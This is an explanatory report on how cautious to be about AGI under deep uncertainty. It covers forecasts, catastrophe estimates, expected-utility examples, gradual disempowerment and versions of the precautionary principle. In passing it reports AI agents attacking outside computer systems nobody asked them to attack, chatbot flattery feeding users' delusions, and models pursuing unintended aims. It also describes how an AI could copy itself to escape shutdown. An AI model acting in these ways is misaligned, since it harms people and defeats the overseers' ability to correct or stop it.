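# Precaution under uncertainty about AI that could automate most intellectual work

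## The technology, the decision and the kinds of uncertainty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it. Some of their senior researchers think the attempt could kill everyone, while others who follow the field put the chance of that at or near zero. Nobody has a reliable way to settle this disagreement in advance, so companies, governments and the public have to decide how cautious to be without reliable odds. This is an old problem, and most of the principles for dealing with it, which come from environmental law, economics and philosophy, are older than the AI industry. Whether they call for more caution about AGI than about an ordinary new technology depends first on what AGI would be, what the choices are, and what kind of uncertainty surrounds them.

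### What AGI would do, and how far AI has come

OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to the September 2026 Axios article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Read literally, that includes plumbing and nursing. Most of the debate concerns intellectual work, such as programming, accounting, legal drafting, research and management, and this report's definition is limited to that. The word "most" sets a high bar, so a system that writes excellent software but cannot handle a lawsuit or plan a budget does not qualify. The definition also concerns what AI can do, and a firm may take years to hand over work that a machine could already do. Superintelligence goes further and means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Automated AI research means AI systems designing and training their successors,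 and when this no longer needs people at all, it is usually called recursive self-improvement.

As of December 2026, AI has exceeded most experts' expectations in mathematics and programming. Axios reported that in September an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In May, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, credited one Anthropic model with an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue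 of $100 billion. AI now speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia have begun to speak of AGI's arrival. Yet Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and unawareness

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed keeping the word "risk" for cases where the chances are "a quantity susceptible of measurement", meaning that people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes or can estimate them well. A casino faces risk in this sense because it knows the odds of its roulette wheel. So does a company that has checked an AI system's reading of 100,000 invoices and wants to predict how many mistakes the system will make in the next thousand, provided the new invoices resemble the old ones.

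Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses John Maynard Keynes's example of the price of copper twenty years from now. Keynes made a similar distinction in the same year as Knight. An AI example would be whether a foreign government steals the files of a particular leading model within five years. There are only two possible outcomes, but there is no long run of similar cases from which to calculate a rate.

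Many economists deny that this category exists. They argue that anyone can be pressed for a probability, and that a person's willingness to bet reveals one. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes, replies that a political scientist could supply a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. The disagreement is partly about degree. Sunstein describes a middle ground of "bounded" uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically a case of risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is almost no help.

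Deep uncertainty is a broader category. Decision analysts use the term when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of how things work, or the value of the outcomes. For example, a seaside town must decide how high to build a wall meant to last until 2100. Its engineers disagree about how ice sheets melt, and its residents disagree about how much view and beach they would give up to protect the houses behind the wall. The effect of AGI on working life is uncertain in the same ways. One economist models AI as a tool that raises what each worker can earn, while another models it as a replacement that drives wages down. They may also disagree about whether a life without paid work is a loss.

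In all these cases, people at least have a list of what might happen. Unawareness means not having thought of some possible outcomes; Sunstein discusses a similar idea, which he calls "ignorance". For example, a tenant checks a flat for damp, noise and rent, signs the lease, and learns in the first week that the street closes for a market every Saturday. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes an AI case in which Amazon's recommendation algorithm offered a poison to people who then used it to kill themselves. An engineer tuning a shop's recommendations to increase sales would probably not have listed that outcome. Examples of unawareness always come from the past, because anyone who can name an outcome is no longer unaware of it.

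Sunstein gives three reasons why it can be impossible to assign a probability to an event. The event may be new or unrepeatable, it may arise from parts of a system that interact unpredictably, or the factors that decide it may be too numerous and too hard to identify. AGI fits all three. There has been no earlier AGI from which to estimate a frequency, and the result will depend on how rival companies, governments and the AI systems themselves respond to one another. Forecasts offer a more direct test than this argument from the nature of the event. If AGI were a matter of risk, careful forecasters looking at the same evidence should reach similar estimates.

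### Forecasts of AGI

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, published new forecast dates for two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI so capable that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and so could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

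The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Its April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The panel's dates are conditional on that happening.

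The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered a third view. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's update but thought some people were taking it too far.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
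| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 50% by 2047 |

The gap is wider than the dates suggest. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives a roughly 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a higher chance of reaching a harder milestone more than a decade earlier. Wording and timing explain some of the gap. The panel's version of AGI has to be on sale, affordable and acknowledged by a majority. The panel also answered six months sooner, before METR published the estimate of AI's effect on research that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. But these differences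 cannot explain the whole gap, because forecasts vary with the choice of method even within one team. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending current trends, and their central dates for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

The experts disagree with each other, and each is also uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier report on the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if anyone knew how to pick the right expert, that expert's forecast would still cover a wide range.

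Forecasters' past results might show whom to believe. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public missed by the most, and AI experts by less. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. The panel's forecast was better but still too slow. Murphy and colleagues report that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's model produced its proof within a year of that report.

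Pulling every forecast forward would not correct for this, because some forecasts were already too fast. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic by Todd's reckoning, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and jobs by now. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The same scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In August, the most aggressive forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as the group now believes it has.

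The record is a good reason not to rely on the panel's later dates, but it gives little support to any particular earlier date. Experts disagree about both the probabilities and which trend to extend, a situation known as deep uncertainty.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Estimates of how badly AGI might go vary even more. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment science (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), says more than 10% within a decade. Shendruk reports estimates of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and over 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, while OpenAI's Sam Altman says only that the number is above zero.

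Surveys give lower medians and equally long tails. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including AI specialists and forecasters, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. In nearly every group the answers ranged from 0% to about 75%, and the highest group median was 4.75%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newer panel's estimates for a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The estimated chance of catastrophe therefore depends on the pace of progress, which the same experts also disagree about.

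Shendruk objects to putting any probability on extinction by AI. Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights, but an estimate of extinction by AI is "a hunch with a percent sign", and averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. This is largely right about the evidence, and it is a reason to treat the question as one of deep uncertainty instead of risk. But it doesn't show that the danger is small. Someone who rejects Irving's 50% for lack of data has no better data for 0%, and a developer still has to decide whether to go ahead.

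### Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theory breaks such a choice into parts. Acts are the options open to the person deciding. States are the ways the world might be, and the person neither controls nor knows which one is actual. Each combination of an act and a state leads to an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how good or bad it is.

Suppose a developer has finished training a powerful AI system. The developer can launch it now, test it first, or never launch it. The system may be safe, have a hazard that tests would find, or have a hazard that tests would miss.

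| Act | Safe | Hazard that tests would find | Hazard that tests would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Wait and test | 90 | −10 | −1000 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented for illustration. Zero represents the world without the system. A safe launch brings a benefit of 100, and delaying it for testing reduces that benefit by 10. If the tests find a hazard, the developer shelves the system and loses only the 10. If the tests miss a hazard, the developer launches the system, and the disaster is as bad as it would have been without tests. The bottom row makes the generous assumption that nobody else builds the same thing.

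An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the probability of the state it belongs to. Let the probabilities be 90% for safe, 8% for a hazard that tests would find and 2% for one they would miss:

- Launch now: 0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × (−1000) + 0.02 × (−1000) = 90 − 80 − 20 = **−10**
- Wait and test: 0.90 × 90 + 0.08 × (−10) + 0.02 × (−1000) = 81 − 0.8 − 20 = **60.2**
- Never launch: **0**

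Maximizing expected utility means choosing the act with the highest total, which here is waiting. Launching at once is the worst of the three even though the system is very probably safe. On average, testing loses 9 points (a 90% chance of losing 10) but gains 79.2 (an 8% chance of turning −1000 into −10).

These results depend on the three probabilities, especially the last. If the 8% stays fixed and probability moves from "safe" to "hazard that tests would miss", the value of waiting and testing falls below zero once the missed hazard passes about 7.5%, and never launching becomes the best option. The experts' figures for catastrophe are not estimates of this probability, but they fall on both sides of 7.5% and give an idea of how precisely anyone can estimate such a number. Some decision theorists respond with rules that don't use probabilities, while others keep the probabilities and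 ask what evidence would narrow them.

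## Why automating intellectual work might call for unusual caution

Societies usually handle a new technology by letting people use it, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Early carmakers did not consider safety their responsibility, and it took the better part of a century to work out good rules for cars. Many people died in the meantime, but cars never threatened anyone's ability to write the rules. Unusual caution would mean spending more time and money on preventing harm before it appears than people would for an ordinary technology with equally large benefits. The case for treating AGI this way is that trial and error might fail. It has five premises:

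1. **Scope.** Every sector uses intellectual work, so AGI's errors could strike everywhere at once.
2. **Speed.** AI can do AI research, so the technology could change faster than people can respond.
3. **Irreversibility.** Nobody could undo some of the possible outcomes.
4. **Weakened correction.** AGI may displace the people and institutions that normally fix a technology's harms.
5. **Unequal costs.** Developers decide how fast to go, but other people would bear most of the harm.

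The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI will spread slowly enough, and under enough human control, for the ordinary approach to work.

### Scope

Most machines replace one kind of work, but AGI could by definition do most kinds of intellectual work, which hospitals, banks, courts and power companies all depend on. If these institutions all rely on the same few AI models, their mistakes will tend to happen together.

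Suppose ten hospitals use ten unrelated diagnostic systems, each with a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. The chance that all ten systems fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If the hospitals share one system, the chance that all ten are affected is 1%. The average number of hospitals affected is 0.1 a year either way, but when a shared system fails, there may be no working hospital left to take the others' patients.

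Slow harms from AGI may also be hard to trace to their cause. Doctors learn that a drug is harmful by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. If every part of society adopts AGI at about the same time, there will be no such control group, and people will struggle to tell whether AGI caused, for example, a decline in students' ability to reason.

Software already fails in correlated ways. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of worms (malicious programs that copy themselves), which spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They conclude that society should avoid depending on a few suppliers, and that restricting who may build powerful AI would make the problem worse. They also expect adoption to be uneven. They examined about 50 uses of software to make predictions about people, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied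 on decades-old statistical methods. If courts adopt AI twenty years later than advertisers, they can learn from the advertisers' mistakes. Uneven adoption weakens the premise considerably, but only until the late adopters start using AI too.

### Speed

Unlike a steam engine, AI can already do part of the work of designing its successors. The most detailed public evidence is in *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's research institute in June 2026. As of May, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that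 AI let them produce about four times as much, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and the evidence that AI can do this is mixed. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, scored so that 0% matched a simple baseline and 100% was the best result anyone could expect. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

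In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, concludes from two August 2026 case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

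Even a large gain in one part of research may not speed up the whole by much. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 80% of the work go eight times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 3.3 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the other 20% would limit the overall speedup to five times. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

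The limit on how much AI can speed up research rises steeply as the last human tasks are automated. If AI did 99% of the work instantly, research could go a hundred times faster. METR estimates from a simple model that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, according to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. However, METR's figure is a share of tasks, and the last 1% of tasks could take much more than 1% of the time, especially if they include waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips.

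It is not clear that faster research has made AI improve faster. The Institute for Progress reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had found no recent speed-up in general capability as of August 2026. There are signs of one on software tasks, where Anthropic says the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before that. This means task length grows eightfold each year instead of about threefold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei can see its unreleased models, but also has a stake in how people see them. Epoch and Amodei could both be right if the change came too late for Epoch's data. New advances may also get harder to find as fast as AI speeds up the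 search, in which case automated research would only keep progress on its current path.

AI now does a large share of the work at one leading company, but a general acceleration is plausible rather than proven. The premise requires only that AI change faster than people can respond, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulation is too slow even for the current pace.

### Irreversibility

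The concern here is with outcomes that would leave no chance to try again. Many of the other harms people fear from AI are reversible. For example, an employer can rehire staff, and a court can overturn a wrong verdict.

One reason for caution is the risk of losing control. Today's models occasionally pursue aims that their developers did not intend. Anthropic warns that if such models build their successors, these faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." People can switch off a faulty program today because they control the computers it runs on. They could not switch off an AI that had copied itself to machines around the world and could stop anyone from deleting the copies.

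Another reason for caution is that power could become entrenched. The Institute for Progress warns that a company that kept its best AI for its own use could gain a large advantage in business, cyberattacks or persuasion. A government could do the same. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse orders or rebel, but a dictator with AGI and capable robots might not need them.

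Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions becomes so well protected that later generations cannot change it. If the slaveholding governments of 1800 could have given machines permanent power to enforce their laws, slavery might still be legal. Every period probably has its own moral blind spots, so locking in today's values could be a disaster even if nearly everyone now agreed with them.

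Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. This is a good argument for research, but a weaker one for carrying on as normal in the meantime, because continued AI development could increase the risk, while nobody was pushing the asteroid closer to Earth.

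A better objection is that precautions can be irreversible too. If governments license only a few companies to build advanced AI, they may reduce the risk of losing control of it but help those companies entrench their power. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer steps that people can undo, both in regulating AI and in building it. Economists call the benefit of being able to change course option value.

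### Weakened correction and gradual disempowerment

The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases. People could discover this because doctors were still diagnosing sepsis without it. To fix a technology's harms, a society needs people who understand the work well enough to notice mistakes and people who can force a change, such as customers who can go elsewhere, workers who can strike, and voters. AGI that automates most intellectual work could weaken both groups at the same time.

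Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this into an argument that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI staging a takeover. They first explain why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want, and governments need taxpayers. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

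If AI became better and cheaper than people at most work, companies that kept people in charge of their decisions would lose business to those that didn't. Employers and students would stop investing in skills that machines would soon have. As wages shrank relative to other income, ordinary people would have less influence over what the economy produces. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favor of further automation.

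People might not notice that they are losing economic influence if their pay is rising. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60% going to wages, which Kulveit and colleagues say was roughly the US share for over a century. AI then raises output to 400, while the share going to wages falls to 20%. Total pay rises from 60 to 80, so workers are a third richer, but their share of income has fallen by two-thirds and the economy increasingly serves someone else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich. A government could replace lost wages with a basic income, but people who live on such payments cannot threaten to stop working.

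Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out people who see what is happening, organize and fight back. Public backlash severely limited nuclear power in many countries, and a backlash against AI has begun. The Institute for Progress describes a proposed ban on AI data centers and a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

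Jedlička is right that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable. But resisting it depends on bargaining power that AI may erode, since a strike works only while the employer needs the workers. Even without predicting the final outcome, we can still make the more modest claim that people will find it harder to correct mistakes the longer they wait.

### Unequal costs

Developers make money if AI succeeds, but everyone bears the harm if it fails badly. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June, far less than a global catastrophe would cost.

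In the earlier example of a developer with a new AI system, launching at once had an expected value of −10 for the world, and testing first had an expected value of 60.2. Suppose the developer gets a fifth of the benefits, pays a fifth of the cost of abandoning a system that fails its tests, and bears a hundredth of any disaster. The developer's own expected values are then:

- Launch now: 0.2 × 90 − 0.01 × 100 = **17**
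- Wait and test: 0.2 × (81 − 0.8) − 0.01 × 20 = **15.8**

Testing is far better for the world, but the developer does slightly better by launching immediately. Competition strengthens this incentive, because customers may not wait for a developer that tests first.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with known solutions. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines in the US all neglected safety while the harm fell on other people, until regulation made the companies bear the cost. Caution can also be good for business. Waymo, a self-driving company with a reputation for putting safety first, outlasted the less careful Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these incentives work less well when harm is hard to trace to a product, as with social media.

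Governments should not leave decisions about AGI to its developers, but the same was true of steamboats. With AGI, however, the usual solutions, such as fines and lawsuits, may not work. They mostly follow the harm, and they require a working legal system and a company rich enough to pay.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in importance. Their main claim is that several slow steps separate an advance in AI from its effect on society. Researchers discover a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. People can intervene at every step.

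The later steps have taken decades in the past. Electricity had no clear effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and their workers' jobs. People may also use AI less than the number of users suggests. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

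*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up, extends the argument to AI that improves itself. It argues that such AI is unlikely to lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI. Even a better-designed AI would still depend on clinical trials, safety regulators and customers. Anthropic partly agrees, noting that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

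Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable AI that cannot spend money, send messages or alter files has little power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable AI will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. Companies can do this by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and installing automatic cut-offs. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and asks what will be left when machines take over brain work too. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control.

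They recommend a policy of resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover. It includes better cyberdefenses, reporting of AI incidents, and more technical expertise in government, all of which would help whether or not AI proves catastrophic. They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. In the blogger Stephen Downes's summary, they object that extraordinary measures restrict people because of undemonstrated harms, burden those who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal democratic procedures. The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, a reluctance that is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on this policy.

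As Todd noted, AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, which supports part of this view. But AI companies adopt AI much faster than other businesses do. Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to having Claude write most of it in about fifteen months. An AI could therefore escape control inside the company that built it long before most of the economy had adopted it. Limiting its access may also be harder than it sounds. According to Amodei, in 2026 AI agents at more than one company attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

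The deepest disagreement is over whether competition will favor human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on human control to lose. Each could be right at a different stage. While AI is less reliable than its supervisors, supervision prevents enough mistakes to justify its expense. Once AI is more reliable than they are, supervision looks like a needless expense, even if it is the only protection against a rare disaster. Code review at Anthropic is a small example. When human reviewers couldn't keep up with Claude, the company did not slow it down to match them, and an automated reviewer now checks proposed changes.

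Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, and they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Past fears and multiplied benefits

Critics of unusual caution also point to past fears that proved exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, notes that calls to prevent speculative AI risks resemble earlier calls for arguably excessive regulation of nuclear energy. According to Import AI (2026), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that people have a very poor record of predicting how technologies will develop.

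But people have also failed to foresee harms that did occur. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone expected "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery appears to feed a user's delusions. And no historical record could include a fear of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to write it. Past false alarms are a good reason to doubt detailed predictions of harm, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could recover if something went wrong.

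The other argument is that a technology with so many uses also has more benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. AGI's scope does not change the best decision if it multiplies benefits and harms equally. If every outcome in the earlier example were ten times larger, testing first would still be better, at 602 compared with −100 for launching at once. Scope therefore justifies extra caution only if the harms grow more than the benefits, or if the harms are permanent while the benefits are only delayed. Delaying benefits can also do permanent harm, since patients may die waiting for a cure.

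### Electricity, nuclear power and engineered pathogens

Older technologies help to separate the premises. The table leaves out unequal costs, because that premise applies to some degree to all of them.

| Technology | Used in every sector | Improves or spreads by itself | Could do permanent harm across society | Could displace those who would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | No | Unlikely | No |
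| Nuclear power | No | No | Unlikely; accidents do mostly local harm | No |
| Engineered pathogens | No | Spreads | Yes | No, short of a collapse |
| AGI | Yes | Possibly both | Possibly | Possibly |

Wide use alone does not call for unusual caution. Electricity reached every sector, and modern countries could not now give it up, but people could still see that bad wiring caused fires and make it safer. Nuclear accidents can contaminate land for generations, but the rest of society can still investigate, regulate and close plants. A technology can also deserve great caution without being widely used. Few people handle engineered pathogens, but one that escaped could spread around the world, and nobody could recover it. AI adds to this danger because models can already design working viral genomes, according to the Institute for Progress.

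A pathogen cannot do research, however, and it does not make doctors' skills unnecessary. In those two respects AGI would be new.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The case for unusual caution rests on two premises, that mistakes with AGI may be irreversible and that society may become less able to correct them. If people could undo any mistake, and kept the skills and power to do so, trial and error would work for AGI as it did for electricity. Either premise is enough if the possible harm is society-wide and its probability is not negligible. Pathogens call for unusual caution because of irreversibility alone, and even a reversible mistake can become permanent if society loses the ability to correct it.

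The argument for caution does not depend on scope or speed, though both strengthen it. With wider scope, a mistake would reach more people, and with greater speed, they would have less time to catch it. Epoch found no speed-up, but the conclusion still holds because gradual disempowerment could happen at today's pace. The unequal distribution of losses mainly affects who should insist on caution.

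The best evidence, such as measurements of how much code AI writes and how many people use it, supports the premises that matter less. The case for unusual caution rests largely on reasoning, because no society has yet had to correct its mistakes while no longer needing its own people's work.

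## The precautionary principle and whether it is coherent

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The rules are meant to prevent delays like the one over smoking. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues recall in *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) that researchers strongly suspected smoking of causing lung cancer long before they could demonstrate it, and many smokers died in the meantime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as another example. European governments adopted the principle in the 1980s, and it became the basis of a 1987 treaty against dumping toxic substances in the North Sea. It now appears in many environmental agreements, but some philosophers think it cannot guide decisions at all.

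### Three wordings

The most cited wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from postponing "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment because full scientific certainty is lacking, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and went further. Their statement said people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the precautions need not be cost-effective. The group also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, and wanted the decision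 to be made openly and democratically after considering every alternative, including doing nothing.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lies between these two. The Commission wanted measures to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already in place. It also wanted officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and to review the measures as new data arrived. Officials could also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. One aim of these conditions was to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism.

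The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a harm that triggers it, a standard of evidence that the threat must meet, and a remedy.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
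| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the activity's proponents must prove their case |
| European Commission | Harm to the environment or to human, animal or plant health | Grounds for concern, with too little data for a full risk assessment | Proportionate measures, open to review |

A precautionary rule can require companies to study alternatives without banning anything. Under a 1989 Massachusetts law, companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must regularly study how they could use less, but do not have to adopt any particular alternative. According to Raffensperger and colleagues, between 1990 and 1995 these companies cut their toxic emissions by more than two-thirds and their use of the chemicals by 20%, and saved about $15 million. A similar rule for AI could require developers to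 study whether a narrower system would do the same job as AGI. It would probably achieve less, because a factory can often replace a solvent with something equally useful, but a narrower system would lack the generality that gives AGI much of its commercial value.

### Weak and strong versions for AGI

Weak versions of the principle only take away an excuse for inaction. A weak version for AGI, modeled on Rio, might read:

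> If AGI could plausibly cause serious or irreversible harm, a lack of proof is no reason to postpone cost-effective safeguards.

Strong versions forbid an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe:

> Nobody may build or release AGI until its developer has shown that it will not cause serious harm.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds Rio's wording close to a truism, because no reasonable rule would require full certainty before recommending cost-effective action against a serious threat. That is true, but people sometimes argue that nothing should be done about a danger because it is unproven, and the weak version rules this argument out. It can also be demanding when the stakes are high. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and might prevent a disaster costing $100 trillion. On average it pays for itself if it reduces the chance of disaster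 by more than one in 100,000. However, someone still has to judge whether the safeguard reduces the chance by that much, so applying the "cost-effective" condition requires the probabilities that people lacked in the first place.

The European Union's AI Act applies the precautionary principle to AI, according to *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank. The act sorts AI applications by risk and requires developers of high-risk ones to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. AEI argues that this approach suits older data-analysis software better than systems such as ChatGPT, and prefers separate rules for specific applications. But neither approach offers much protection against an AI that escapes control before it has any application.

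### The paralysis objection

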